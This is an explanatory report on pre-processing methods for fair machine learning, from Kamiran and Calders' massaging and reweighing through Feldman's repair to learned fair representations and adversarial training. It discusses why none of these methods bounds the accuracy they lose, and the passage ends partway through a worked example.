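# Hiding a sensitive attribute to make machine learning fair, and the missing bounds on lost accuracy

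## What it means to hide a sensitive attribute, and what a bound on the loss would say

Machine learning models help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. They learn from records of people and past decisions, and can end up treating men and women, or Black and white applicants, differently even if nobody intended it. One family of remedies alters the records before training so that nobody can infer a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, from them. People can then train any model they like on the altered records. Researchers call this pre-processing, or fair representation learning when a model learns the alteration from data.

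Altering data also throws away information that honest users wanted. Much of this literature measured the lost accuracy on a few datasets but proved nothing about it, as Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018) remarked in passing in *The Price of Fair PCA*.

### The pipeline

X denotes a person's features, A the sensitive attribute, and Y the target to be predicted. A data producer applies a function f to the features and passes the representation Z = f(X) to a data user, who trains a model g on Z and Y and makes decisions Ŷ = g(Z). Throughout, A, Y and Ŷ take the values 0 and 1.

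*Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) gives a lending example in which a credit bureau produces the data, a bank uses it, and a government authority regulates. The bank has an incentive to predict defaults well, perhaps at the expense of fairness, so the three parties leave fairness to the bureau. The bureau needs to see A to learn f, but it does not need Y, which may come from the bank's confidential loan history. The bureau may therefore choose f without knowing what anyone will use Z for.

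Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, distinguish two kinds of buyer that a data producer might face. An indifferent buyer wants accuracy and does not care whether the results are fair, while an adversarial buyer actively tries to discriminate. A producer who can rule out the worst the adversarial buyer could do has also guarded against the indifferent one.

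### Why deleting the column is not enough

The obvious choice of f, which deletes A and changes nothing else, fails because of proxies, which are features from which A can be wholly or partly inferred. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the examples of a name on a résumé, which is a single feature, and a browsing history, which is a combination of features. In the classic case, redlining, lenders used an applicant's neighbourhood as a stand-in for race.

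The standard dataset for showing this is the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), a table of 48,842 people from 1994 US census data. The task is to predict from 14 features whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. One feature is sex. Another is "relationship", whose six possible values include "Husband" and "Wife", so deleting the sex column still leaves the sex of most married people in the data.

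Learning algorithms quickly find proxies for a deleted attribute. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) simulates a bank that deletes sex from the Adult dataset and trains a decision tree to predict income. The tree's first split is on the relationship attribute.

One could also delete that column and any others that look suspicious. Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023) tried roughly this in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness*. They first removed sex and marital status from Adult and trained classifiers to guess sex from the remaining columns. The classifiers were right about 85 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for always guessing "male". They then also removed age, race and every column whose correlation with a sensitive attribute exceeded 0.35. Six features remained, including occupation, education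 and weekly hours. Accuracy at guessing sex fell to about 75 percent, still above the rate for always guessing "male".

The second round of deletions lowered accuracy on the income task without fully hiding the sensitive attribute. The best income classifier, a boosted-tree model called XGBoost, fell from 87.0 to 83.8 percent accuracy. Logistic regression fell from 81.0 to 73.7 percent, which is worse than answering "no" for everybody (about 75 percent).

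The Adult dataset comes up often in this report, so its oddities matter. In the 45,222 records used in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019), 67.3 percent of the people are men. The base rate, the share of a group whose true outcome is positive, is 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) counted 118 articles that used Adult, more than for any other dataset, and called its prediction task contrived. The task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 1994, which is not how anyone decides on loans. Because so few women earned that much, "no" is usually the right answer for them. *Retiring Adult* (2021) reports that a plain logistic regression is 92.7 percent accurate on women and 85 percent overall, whereas the more usual problem is a model that does worse on the disadvantaged group.

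### Two kinds of fairness and one kind of error

Demographic parity requires that every group receive positive decisions at the same rate. The parity gap measures how far a decision rule falls short:

gap(Ŷ) = | P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) |

The definition of demographic parity does not include Y. On the Adult dataset, a perfect predictor of income would have a gap of 0.310 − 0.113 = 0.197, so it would be unfair by this definition.

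Equalized odds requires the groups to have the same true positive rate (the share of people with Y = 1 who get a positive decision) and the same false positive rate (the share of people with Y = 0 who get one). A predictor that is always correct satisfies both requirements.

When base rates differ, no useful decision rule can satisfy both definitions. A group's rate of positive decisions is its base rate times its true positive rate, plus the remainder (one minus the base rate) times its false positive rate. Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true and false positive rates. If their base rates differ, their overall rates of positive decisions can then match only if the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. Such a rule gives positive decisions to people with Y = 1 and people with Y = 0 at the same rate, so it is useless for predicting Y.

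Then there is the error of somebody trying to guess A. An adversary is a model trained to infer A from Z. Raw accuracy is a poor score for it, since on Adult the guess "male" is right two times in three without looking at the data. The balanced error rate averages the two groups' error rates instead. For a guess Â,

BER(Â) = ½ P(Â = 1 | A = 0) + ½ P(Â = 0 | A = 1)

An adversary that has learned nothing about the sensitive attribute has a balanced error of one half. For example, if it always guesses "male", it classifies every man correctly and every woman incorrectly.

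### Why hiding limits unfairness

The appeal of hiding A rests on one short inequality. Take any decision Ŷ that someone makes from Z, and label the groups so that A = 1 is the one with more positive decisions. Write BER* for the lowest balanced error that any adversary can reach from Z. Then

gap(Ŷ) = 1 − P(Ŷ = 0 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = 1 − 2 BER(Ŷ) ≤ 1 − 2 BER*

The proof works by treating the decision as a guess at A. If a bank approves men more often than women, then "approved, so probably a man" is a guess with some balanced error, and the best adversary's error is no higher. McNamara and colleagues prove the bound in this form. They also show that it is tight, since the best adversary's guess is itself a decision that some user could make. Madras and colleagues prove the same result with a nearly identical argument.

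If no adversary can get its balanced error below 0.45, no decision made from Z can have a parity gap above 0.10. This holds for every user and every target, including targets not yet thought of. *FARE* (2022) calls such a limit on the gap a fairness certificate.

The accuracy and F1 scores that Cornacchia and colleagues report on Adult imply that their XGBoost adversary had a balanced error of about 0.13 with sex and marital status removed, and 0.29 after the heavier deletions. A user bent on discriminating could therefore still reach a parity gap of about 0.74 in the first case and 0.42 in the second. The inequality covers this worst case, which can be far from the typical one. Ordinary users have much smaller gaps. Zhao and Gordon's neural network, for example, was trained only to predict income and had a gap of 0.189.

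BER* is the error of the best possible adversary, but in practice people measure the error of the best one they managed to train. A weak adversary makes the data look safer than it is, and McNamara and colleagues point out that a party who cares only about accuracy has a reason to pick a weak one. The choice of adversary can matter a lot. On another dataset, German Credit, Cornacchia and colleagues' neural network scored 0.51 at ranking men above women, where 0.5 is chance, while XGBoost scored 0.71 on the same columns. That test set had only 100 records, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* warns that the sex label in German Credit is unreliable, so I would not rely on the exact figures.

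The inequality also does not cover equalized odds. For that, Madras and colleagues need an adversary that sees Y as well as Z, so the producer can no longer work without the target. The inequality also limits the difference between two rates, not their ratio. If a bank approves one man in a thousand and no women, its parity gap is only 0.001, but the ratio of women's approval rate to men's is zero, the worst possible value.

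### Four guarantees that sound alike

Work in this area attaches the word "guarantee" to at least four different statements:

- Hiding: no adversary in some class guesses A from Z with a balanced error below ½ − ε.
- Fairness: no decision made from Z has a parity gap (or an equalized-odds gap) above δ.
- Small distortion: the transformation moves the data by at most D on average, for example in mean squared distance between X and f(X).
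- Limited degradation: the best loss reachable from Z is at most τ worse than the best loss reachable from X.

Hiding implies fairness, with δ = 2ε, when the class contains every possible adversary. With a smaller class, the proof covers only decisions in that class, because it uses the decision as an adversary. Experiments in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) show this limit. On income data from Alabama, a tool called Correlation Remover, which removes linear correlation with A, worked best when the downstream model was logistic regression, a linear model, and less well with models built from decision trees. *KINDER* (2026) instead states conditions under which Z, and anything computed from it, is independent of A. In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025), Luo, Wang and colleagues bound the parity gap directly,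 with a method that, with high probability, keeps it below a threshold the producer picks for every downstream prediction.

None of that limits how much accuracy is lost. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) gives the clearest counterexample, a representation Z that maps every person to a random point. No adversary can guess the sensitive attribute from Z better than chance, and every decision based on Z has a parity gap of zero, but Z is useless for prediction because it contains no information about the person.

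Small distortion does not by itself guarantee limited degradation. A small change to the data can substantially reduce accuracy if the target depends on a sharp cutoff. If Y is "earned more than $50,000" and X contains earnings, randomly adding or subtracting a thousand dollars makes the answer unreliable for everyone near the cutoff. Conversely, reordering the columns moves the data a long way in squared distance, but a user who retrains loses no accuracy. Deriving a bound on loss from a bound on distortion requires an extra assumption about smoothness, which McNamara and colleagues add to prove such a bound.

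### What a bound on the loss has to name

A fairness bound can leave future uses unspecified because it limits what every user can do. A bound on degradation needs details about the use because it concerns what a particular user can still do.

The first thing to specify is the task, because no small bound can cover every task. A user who wants to predict A itself, say to find out whether a programme reaches women, can't do so from a representation that hides A perfectly. The task also determines which values of τ are meaningful. On Adult, ignoring all the features and always answering "no" gives about 25 percent error, against 13 percent for Cornacchia and colleagues' best classifier, so discarding all the information raises the error by about twelve points. A theorem that capped the rise at fifteen points would be practically uninformative, because it would hold even for the random map.

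The bound also has to specify the loss function and the baseline. Classification error, squared error and reconstruction error need not rise together. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) proves results for downstream users but acknowledges that their models have different built-in loss functions. It expects the effect to be modest, which may well be right, but does not prove it. Degradation as defined above is measured against the best model on X, fair or not. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) instead defines a "cost of fair representation" relative to the best fair classifier. That figure can be much smaller because it excludes the loss caused by requiring fairness.

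The accuracy lost can depend entirely on the model class. Suppose u and v are independent fair coin flips, Y = u, and f replaces u with a bit recording whether u and v differ, while keeping v. No information is lost, since u can be recovered from that bit and v. A model that can use any rule therefore still predicts Y perfectly, but the best linear classifier goes from no errors to getting one case in four wrong.

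A bound that relies on a particular data distribution also has to describe that distribution. *Retiring Adult* rebuilt the Adult dataset with the actual incomes and varied the income threshold from $6,000 to $70,000. How well each fairness method worked depended on the threshold, so a trade-off measured at $50,000 is weak evidence about the trade-off at $30,000, and even weaker evidence about another country or decade.

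Finally, sample size matters because all the quantities above are properties of a population, while everyone in the pipeline works from a finite table. A producer can hide A in the records at hand and still leak it in new ones. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* is largely about extending fairness certificates from the sample to the population, and McNamara and colleagues left the finite-sample case to future work. Sample size also affects the user's loss, because even if Z still permits an accurate model, finding that model may take more records than the user has.

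## Editing the records, 2008 to 2015

The first methods used simple rules to turn one ordinary table of records into another. Around 2008, researchers began to search past decisions for discriminatory patterns. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, took up the next problem, how to train a fair classifier on unfair records. They measured unfairness by the parity gap and wanted a classifier that could make predictions without A.

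### Suppression, massaging and reweighing

Suppression deletes the sensitive attribute and then, one at a time, the columns that correlate with it most. Kamiran and Calders used it as a baseline. Deleting only the sensitive attribute barely changed the parity gap of their decision trees on Adult, which was 0.165 with the sex column and 0.167 without it. On the 2001 Dutch census, where the task was to predict who holds a prestigious job, the same step cut the gap from 0.349 to 0.179. Deleting more columns narrowed the gap further but lowered accuracy, and almost every other method in their paper gave a better trade-off between the two.

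Massaging changes some labels and leaves the features alone. Kamiran and Calders illustrate it with ten job applicants. Four of the five men and two of the five women got the job, a gap of 0.4 in hiring rates. The researchers train a model on these records to estimate each applicant's chance of being hired. Then they relabel the rejected woman with the highest estimate (40 percent) as hired and the hired man with the lowest estimate (69 percent) as rejected, so three of five in each group now count as hired.

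Each such swap lowers the men's rate by one over the number of men and raises the women's rate by one over the number of women. With groups of size n₀ and n₁ in a table of n people, the number of swaps needed is therefore

M = gap × n₀ × n₁ / n

which here is 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1. Choosing borderline cases keeps the new labels plausible, so the edits should disturb the classifier as little as possible.

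Reweighing changes neither features nor labels. It gives each record a weight, which the learning algorithm uses to decide how much an error on that record matters:

weight = P(A) × P(Y) / P(A, Y)

Each record's weight is the share of the table that its combination, such as "woman, hired", would have if sex and hiring were independent, divided by the share it actually has. Among the ten applicants, hired women get a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 1.5, rejected women 0.67, hired men 0.75 and the one rejected man 2. With these weights, each sex has three hires and two rejections. The fairness toolkit AIF360 includes the method. For learning algorithms that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some records and drop others until the four combinations have the right sizes. Their "preferential" version duplicates and drops the records closest to the borderline between hiring and rejection.

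Massaging and reweighing guarantee that the training labels have no parity gap. They do not hide A, because the features stay the same and an adversary can guess sex from them as easily as before. *Fair mapping* (Gambs, 2022) makes this objection to massaging.

A model trained on balanced labels can still make unbalanced predictions. Suppose a population has as many women as men, and half of each group repays its loans. A credit score is high for every woman, but only for the men who repay. The most accurate rule based on this score approves everyone with a high score, because two thirds of them repay and nobody with a low score does. It approves all the women and half the men, a gap of 0.5, although the labels had no gap.

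In practice the methods worked fairly well. On Adult, preferential sampling cut a decision tree's gap from 0.165 to 0.033, while accuracy on unaltered test records fell from 86.05 to 84.3 percent. Always answering "no" is about 76 percent accurate on this dataset, so the tree lost a little under a fifth of its advantage over a constant guess. The gap fell from 0.179 to 0.001 for a classifier that copies the majority label of the seven most similar records.

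The choice of learning algorithm also affected the results. When Kamiran and Calders combined massaging with nearest-neighbour classifiers and raised the number of neighbours from 1 to 19, both accuracy and the parity gap increased. The few labels that massaging changes resemble random noise, so an algorithm that is less sensitive to noise is also less affected by the correction.

### An early lower bound

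Kamiran and Calders also proved something about lost accuracy. Start from a perfect predictor, whose parity gap equals the difference in base rates. Closing the gap requires mistakes. A wrong approval in the disadvantaged group raises that group's rate by one over its size, and a wrong refusal in the favoured group lowers that group's rate by one over its size. A mistake therefore has more effect in the smaller group, and the cheapest plan makes all of them there. The accuracy lost is then

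loss = (smaller group's share of the population) × (reduction in the gap)

and no classifier can do better. If the total number of positive decisions has to stay fixed, mistakes must come in pairs, one per group, and the loss is twice the product of the two groups' shares, times the reduction in the gap. For the ten applicants that gives 2 × ½ × ½ × 0.4 = 0.2, exactly the two labels in ten that massaging changed.

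In Kamiran and Calders' version of the Adult dataset, 33 percent of the people are women, and the rate of positive labels is 19.45 percentage points higher for men than for women. A perfect predictor of income would lose at least 6.4 percentage points of accuracy if it were changed to reach parity, or at least 8.6 if the number of positive decisions also had to stay the same.

Real classifiers lose less accuracy because some of the changes correct their errors. When predictions are flipped at random within each group, the paper multiplies the expected loss by (2 × acc − 1), where acc is the classifier's accuracy. The decision tree above would have lost about 3.1 points that way. It lost only 1.75 with preferential sampling, probably because that method concentrates on the cases where the model is least sure.

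These results give the least accuracy a fair classifier could lose. They don't give an upper bound on how much accuracy massaging or reweighing might lose on another dataset, and neither does any theorem in the paper.

### The four-fifths rule and the balanced error rate

Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, which goes back to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a hiring practice that shuts out one group can be illegal whatever the employer intended, unless the job really requires it. In guidelines from the late 1970s, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, adopted the four-fifths rule. This rule of thumb treats a selection rate of 80 percent or less of the other group's rate as a sign of disparate impact. For example, if an employer hires half of the men who apply, hiring 40 percent or fewer of the women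 would be such a sign. By late 2026 a proposal to withdraw the EEOC's decades-old hiring guidelines had reached the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency's former chair, Burrows (2026), notes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Civil Rights Act still forbids unjustified disparate impact.

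Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, linked the rule to the balanced error rate. Suppose an employer selects a share β of the disadvantaged group (A = 0) and breaks the rule. The employer must then select at least β / 0.8 = 1.25β of the other group. As a guess that A = 1, "selected" then has a balanced error of at most

½ (β + 1 − 1.25β) = ½ − β/8

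If every adversary has a balanced error above ½ − β/8, no decision that selects a share β or more of the disadvantaged group can break the four-fifths rule. The threshold is 0.45 for β = 0.4 and 0.495 for β = 0.04. In the second case, passing the test requires almost perfect hiding, which would give an error of 0.5.

The dependence on β is a weakness, because hiding limits the difference between two selection rates and not their ratio. Feldman and colleagues estimate β from the dataset, but a later user may be much more selective. On the Adult dataset, the women's base rate gives a threshold of 0.486. A balanced error of 0.49 passes, but a bank could still approve 3 percent of men and 1 percent of women. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that the bound becomes vacuous as β approaches zero.

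They tried the test on the Adult and German Credit datasets and on the exam results of 118 firefighters from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, another Supreme Court case. A few versions of the data passed even though a classifier's selection ratio was slightly below 0.8, which they attributed to error in the estimate of β. Two of their three classifiers were linear, so this was a fairly weak check of a claim about every possible classifier.

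### Moving each score to a common distribution

When data fail the test, Feldman and colleagues repair them one column at a time. For each person, they find the value's rank within that person's group, look up the value at that rank in every group, and replace the original with the median of these. With two groups, the median is the midpoint. A woman at the 90th percentile of women and a man at the 90th percentile of men therefore end up with the same value.

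Full repair gives the column the same distribution in every group, so the column alone gives no information about A. It also preserves the order of people within each group. The common distribution is the one with the smallest total earthmover distance to the original group distributions. Earthmover distance is the average distance values must move to turn one distribution into another. This choice guarantees small distortion, but a bound on lost accuracy came only later, when other researchers recast such repairs as optimal transport and added further conditions.

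A dial λ between 0 and 1 allows partial repair:

new value = (1 − λ) × original value + λ × fully repaired value

The proof that A is hidden covers only a single column, and several columns together can still reveal A. Suppose two yes/no columns always agree for men and always disagree for women, with "yes" and "no" equally common in each column for both sexes. Each column already has the same distribution in both groups, so the repair changes nothing, but anyone who compares the columns can tell every man from every woman. Column-by-column repair can also produce implausible records. Gambs gives the example of someone whose education level is high school but whose degree is a master's or a PhD after the transformation.

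Feldman and colleagues measured utility as one minus the balanced error rate in predicting Y, so a coin flip scores 50 percent. With sex as the sensitive attribute, full repair of Adult lowered utility from about 74 to 72 percent. Repairing for race and sex together lowered utility about as much as the single repair with the larger loss. On German Credit, with age as the sensitive attribute, full repair lowered utility from about 72 to 50 percent, so the repaired data were useless for the task. Feldman and colleagues suspected that the difference came from the datasets. The same theorem about hiding applies in both cases, and a data producer cannot use it to predict which outcome to expect.

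### A repair of ten borrowers

A small example shows where the loss comes from. Ten people have a credit score, and those above 65 repay their loans.

| Rank in group | Group 0 score | Repays | Group 1 score | Repays | Repaired score, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | no | 40 | no | 45 |
| 2 | 60 | no | 50 | no | 55 |
| 3 | 70 | yes | 60 | no | 65 |
| 4 | 80 | yes | 70 | yes | 75 |
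| 5 | 90 | yes | 80 | yes | 85 |

Before the repair, a bank that approves scores above 65 makes no mistakes. It approves three people in group 0 and two in group 1, a parity gap of 0.2. After the repair, an adversary can do no better than chance at guessing a person's group from the score, and every decision based on the score has a parity gap of zero. But two people now have a score of 65, and only one of them repays. Whatever the bank decides at 65, it gets one of them wrong, so its error rate is at least one in ten.

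Kamiran and Calders' formula gives the same figure, ½ × 0.2 = 0.1, and the repair exactly meets the base-rate lower bound that Zhao and Gordon proved in 2019. So no other way of reaching parity would have lost less accuracy on this table. But the producer could not have known the loss in advance, because the repair doesn't use data on who repays.

The same repair can reduce errors when the target is different. In this example the ten original scores are unchanged, but the scores are too low for group 1, whose members repay from 60 upwards. The bank now has to make one mistake on the original scores, because one person at 60 repays and another does not. On the repaired scores, everyone at 65 or above repays and nobody below does, so the repair that added one error in ten with the earlier target now removes one. This is possible because the repair uses A, which adds information that the original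 score did not contain.

Partial repair also does badly in this example. With the original target and any λ below 1, a cutoff of 65 still separates those who repay from those who do not. The bank loses no accuracy, but it approves the same people as before and the gap remains 0.2. At λ = ½ all ten scores are different, so an adversary who knows the table can identify everybody's group, which was impossible before the repair. This happens because the example has only ten people, and with large, smoothly distributed groups partial repair does bring the distributions together. Still, Feldman and colleagues only conjectured that hiding improves steadily with λ, and their conjecture was about a variant of partial repair that works on ranks.

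The repair also requires knowing each person's group. A score of 70 becomes 65 for someone in group 0 and 75 for someone in group 1, so two applicants with identical records can get different decisions.

### Fitting the model with the attribute, then masking it

In 2011 the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed another way to deal with proxies, which was to fit the model with the sensitive attribute included and neutralise the attribute only at prediction time. If repayment depends partly on sex and the sex column is missing, the fitting procedure gives extra weight to features that correlate with sex, such as occupation. If the column is present, sex gets its own coefficient, and the weight on occupation reflects only occupation's own relationship to repayment.

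Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi developed much the same idea under the name train-then-mask in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (2018). They train the most accurate model they can on all the features. They then set A to the same value for everybody, such as "female", and choose the cutoff that gives the highest accuracy on a validation set. People with the same remaining features always get the same decision.

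The second condition in their definition of fairness is that the masked model never reverses the full model's ranking of two members of the same group. They prove that train-then-mask gives the most accurate classifier that meets both conditions, provided the full model first combines the other features into one score and ranks people by that score in the same order within each group. Linear models have this property, but neural networks in general do not. The theorem does not show how much accuracy this classifier loses, and it does not limit the parity gap.

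Ghili and colleagues compared the approaches with a linear classifier on three datasets, hiding sex in Adult, age in German Credit and race in COMPAS, which is used to predict whether defendants reoffend within two years. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Method | Adult accuracy | Adult gap | German accuracy | German gap | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.825 | 0.170 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.768 | 0.35 |
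| Delete A | 0.824 | 0.163 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.765 | 0.22 |
| Train-then-mask | 0.823 | 0.092 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.766 | 0.20 |
| Massaging | 0.807 | 0.053 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.747 | 0.23 |

On Adult, masking nearly halved the gap with almost no loss of accuracy, while massaging closed more of the gap but lost more accuracy. On COMPAS, masking left a smaller gap than massaging and was more accurate. On German Credit, the differences between the two methods are too small to mean much.

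Ghili and colleagues also object to equal rates as a goal. In their example, a college admits three of four applicants from a protected group and two of four others, but it rejects one protected applicant with the same test score and activities as an admitted applicant from the other group. Massaging would equalise the rates by relabelling a protected applicant as rejected or one from the other group as admitted, which would add to the discrimination.

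Under the original target, masking changes nothing for the ten borrowers because group membership adds nothing to the score. The bank still approves everyone above 65, makes no errors and keeps its gap of 0.2. Under the second target, where the score understates group 1, masking leaves one error that the repair would have avoided. Masking also has to happen inside the user's model, so a credit bureau that hands over data cannot do it for the bank.

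## Learning an encoding that hides the attribute, 2013 to 2018

Feldman and colleagues' repair treats each column separately, so several columns together can still reveal A, and train-then-mask has to happen inside the user's model. From 2013, researchers tried to avoid both problems by training an encoder, a function f that takes all of a person's features at once and returns a new list of numbers, Z. Training minimises a weighted sum of penalties, one for leaking A and others for losing useful information.

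### Clean the data once

*Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) made the ambitious claim that a representation cleaned of the sensitive attribute could "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier". A neutral party would clean the data once, and nobody would have to supervise the users afterwards. By comparison, massaging has to be repeated for every new target because it edits the labels, and a fair learning algorithm helps only when users agree to use it.

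Cynthia Dwork and others had proposed this division of labour in 2011. Their method required someone to supply a measure of how similar any two people are, and it produced representations only for people already in the dataset. Zemel and colleagues learned part of the similarity measure from the data, and their encoder also works on new people.

### Prototypes and a three-part objective

The encoder uses K prototypes, v₁ to v_K. Each is an imaginary person with a value for every feature. A real person x becomes a list of K probabilities, which are higher for the prototypes closer to x:

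P(k | x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, v_j))

Here d is a squared distance in which each feature has its own learned weight, and the two groups can have different weights. Training minimises

L = γ × L_parity + β × L_recon + α × L_task

where α, β and γ are numbers that the producer chooses and the three terms are:

- L_parity = Σ_k | average of P(k | x) in group 1 − average of P(k | x) in group 0 |. It is zero when both groups use every prototype equally often.
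- L_recon = Σ_n ‖x_n − x̂_n‖², where x̂_n is the average of the prototypes, weighted by person n's probabilities. It measures how well Z preserves the original features.
- L_task = −Σ_n [ y_n log ŷ_n + (1 − y_n) log(1 − ŷ_n) ], where ŷ_n = Σ_k P(k | x_n) w_k and w_k is a learned prediction for prototype k. It measures how well Z predicts Y.

The L-BFGS optimiser repeatedly adjusts the prototypes, the predictions w_k and the feature weights to reduce L. Zemel and colleagues fixed β at 0.01 and tried values from 0.1 to 10 for α and γ, as well as γ = 0. They then kept the combination with either the smallest parity gap or the highest value of accuracy minus that gap on a validation set.

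Zemel and colleagues compared their method with massaging, using a naive Bayes classifier, and with logistic regression that had a fairness penalty. They used the Adult, German Credit and Heritage Health datasets, the last of which contains 147,473 patients' records. On all three, their method reached very low parity gaps and kept fairly high accuracy. On the Adult test data, the two groups' average probabilities of being assigned to any given prototype differed by at most 0.0027. The researchers also trained an encoder to predict income with the age column removed, then used Z to predict age. Compared with a linear model on the original features, accuracy fell by less than 7 percent, while the parity gap fell by more than 97 percent.

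### Equal averages can still leak

Zemel and colleagues prove that when L_parity is zero, the average prediction ŷ is the same in both groups. The proof relies on ŷ being a weighted sum of the probabilities, so it does not cover "any classification algorithm". Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, pointed out how information can leak. Suppose there are two prototypes. Half the men have probability 1 for the first prototype, the other half have 0, and every woman has 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, so the penalty is zero. But a bank that approves everyone above 0.9 approves half the men and no women, and anyone who sees the probabilities can tell each person's sex.

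The promise would hold if the producer drew one prototype at random for each person and released only that. With 50 prototypes and differences of at most 0.0027, no decision could then have a parity gap above 0.07. But in the age experiment, Zemel and colleagues gave the user the probabilities themselves, which carry more information about both the target and A.

Their own test could not have caught this leakage, because it predicted A from another weighted sum of the probabilities, and such a sum has the same average in both groups whenever the penalty is zero. The predictor's accuracy moved towards 0.5, but they acknowledged that this result was specific to that predictor. When Louizos and colleagues reran the method on the Adult dataset, it had the best accuracy and the smallest parity gap of the methods they compared, yet a random forest, which is a nonlinear classifier, could still predict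 A from the representation.

### The variational fair autoencoder

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. An encoder compresses the features into Z, and a decoder tries to rebuild the features from Z. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder returns a mean and a spread for each person, and Z is a random draw from the bell curve they describe. Louizos and colleagues give the decoder A as a separate input, so Z does not have to carry A for the reconstruction to succeed. In the simplest version, training maximises

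average of log p(x | Z, A) − KL( q(Z | x, A) ‖ p(Z) )

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another. It pulls each person's bell curve, q, towards a standard one, p, which is the same for both groups.

This version ignores Y, and if Y is correlated with A, it may discard what a user needs to predict Y. Louizos and colleagues therefore add a second layer that ties Z to the label. But tying Z to a label that is correlated with A can let A back in, so they also subtract a penalty, with its own weight, called the maximum mean discrepancy:

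MMD = ‖ average of ψ(Z) in group 0 − average of ψ(Z) in group 1 ‖²

Here ψ is a long list of functions of Z. In the example with two prototypes, the average probability is the same for men and women, but the average of its square is 0.5 for men and 0.25 for women, so a list that includes squares detects the difference. With a suitable infinite list and unlimited data, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Louizos and colleagues approximated the MMD with 500 random functions and batches of 100 people.

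Their method hid A better than Zemel and colleagues' method did on the Adult data. The Health data were little use for measuring lost accuracy, because only 15 percent of patients went to hospital and every classifier seemed to predict "no" for everyone.

Hiding an attribute can also improve accuracy. Louizos and colleagues used photographs of 38 people's faces under five lighting directions and tried to hide the lighting. On the original images, logistic regression identified the lighting 96 percent of the time and the person 78 percent of the time. On the new representation, it identified the lighting 57 percent of the time and the person 85 percent of the time. Lighting is unrelated to identity, so removing it removes only noise, but sex and income are correlated in the Adult dataset, so hiding sex also removes information about income. Even in the favourable case of lighting, the hiding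 was incomplete, since guessing at random among five directions would be right 20 percent of the time.

### One step of adversarial training

The MMD checks a list of functions fixed in advance. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, instead trained a neural network to find the differences between the groups. Madras and colleagues used the same general objective in 2018:

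L = α × task loss + β × reconstruction error + γ × adversary's score

The score is high when the adversary guesses A well. Training looks for an encoder, a classifier and a decoder that make L small even though the adversary is making it large. A step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of people, for example 64. The encoder computes Z for each of them, the classifier predicts Y from Z, and the adversary guesses A from Z.
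2. Hold the adversary fixed and change the encoder, classifier and decoder slightly in the direction that lowers L. This lowers the task loss and the adversary's score, as far as the two are compatible.
3. Hold those three networks fixed and change the adversary slightly in the direction that raises its score. Then take the next batch.

In the second stage, changes that lower the task loss often raise the adversary's score. Suppose that relying a little more on occupation would lower the task loss by 0.020 and raise the adversary's score by 0.030. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, L would fall by 0.005, so the encoder would learn to rely more on occupation. If γ were 1 instead, L would rise by 0.010 and the encoder would learn to rely on it less.

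The other terms in the objective keep the encoder from giving everyone the same Z, which would be the best solution if only the adversary's score counted. The encoder and adversary also have to stay roughly in balance. Edwards and Storkey explain that an adversary that is too good gives the encoder only weak signals about how to improve, and one that is too poor gives uninformative signals. They sometimes got better results by pausing the adversary's updates when its accuracy was above, say, 90 percent, and the encoder's updates when the adversary's accuracy was below 60 percent.

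In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) used a variant called gradient reversal. The adversary trains normally, but its gradient is multiplied by −γ before it reaches the encoder, which therefore updates in the opposite direction. They also studied which records to train the adversary on. Using people with both values of Y pushes the encoder towards demographic parity, while using only people with Y = 1 pushes it towards equal true positive rates, because Z may then still reveal A among everyone else.

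On Adult, their network without an adversary had an accuracy of 82.3 percent and a parity gap of 0.191. An adversary trained on equal numbers of men and women narrowed the gap much more than one trained on the dataset's usual mix, and its results varied less between runs, but it also reduced accuracy more. As few as 500 records with a known sex, 1.5 percent of the training data, had a clear effect, which helps a producer who knows A for only a few people.

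### What the adversary's score proves

Madras and colleagues defined the adversary's score as 1 − 2 × its balanced error, so the best possible adversary's score equals the bound on the parity gap given earlier. Their version for equalized odds bounds the difference in false positive rates plus the difference in false negative rates, but neither result bounds the lost accuracy.

Edwards and Storkey had used cross-entropy, a standard loss for training classifiers. Madras and colleagues show with a small example why it can mislead. Let 95 percent of people have A = 0, and let Z be a single bit:

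| | A = 0 | A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Z = 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

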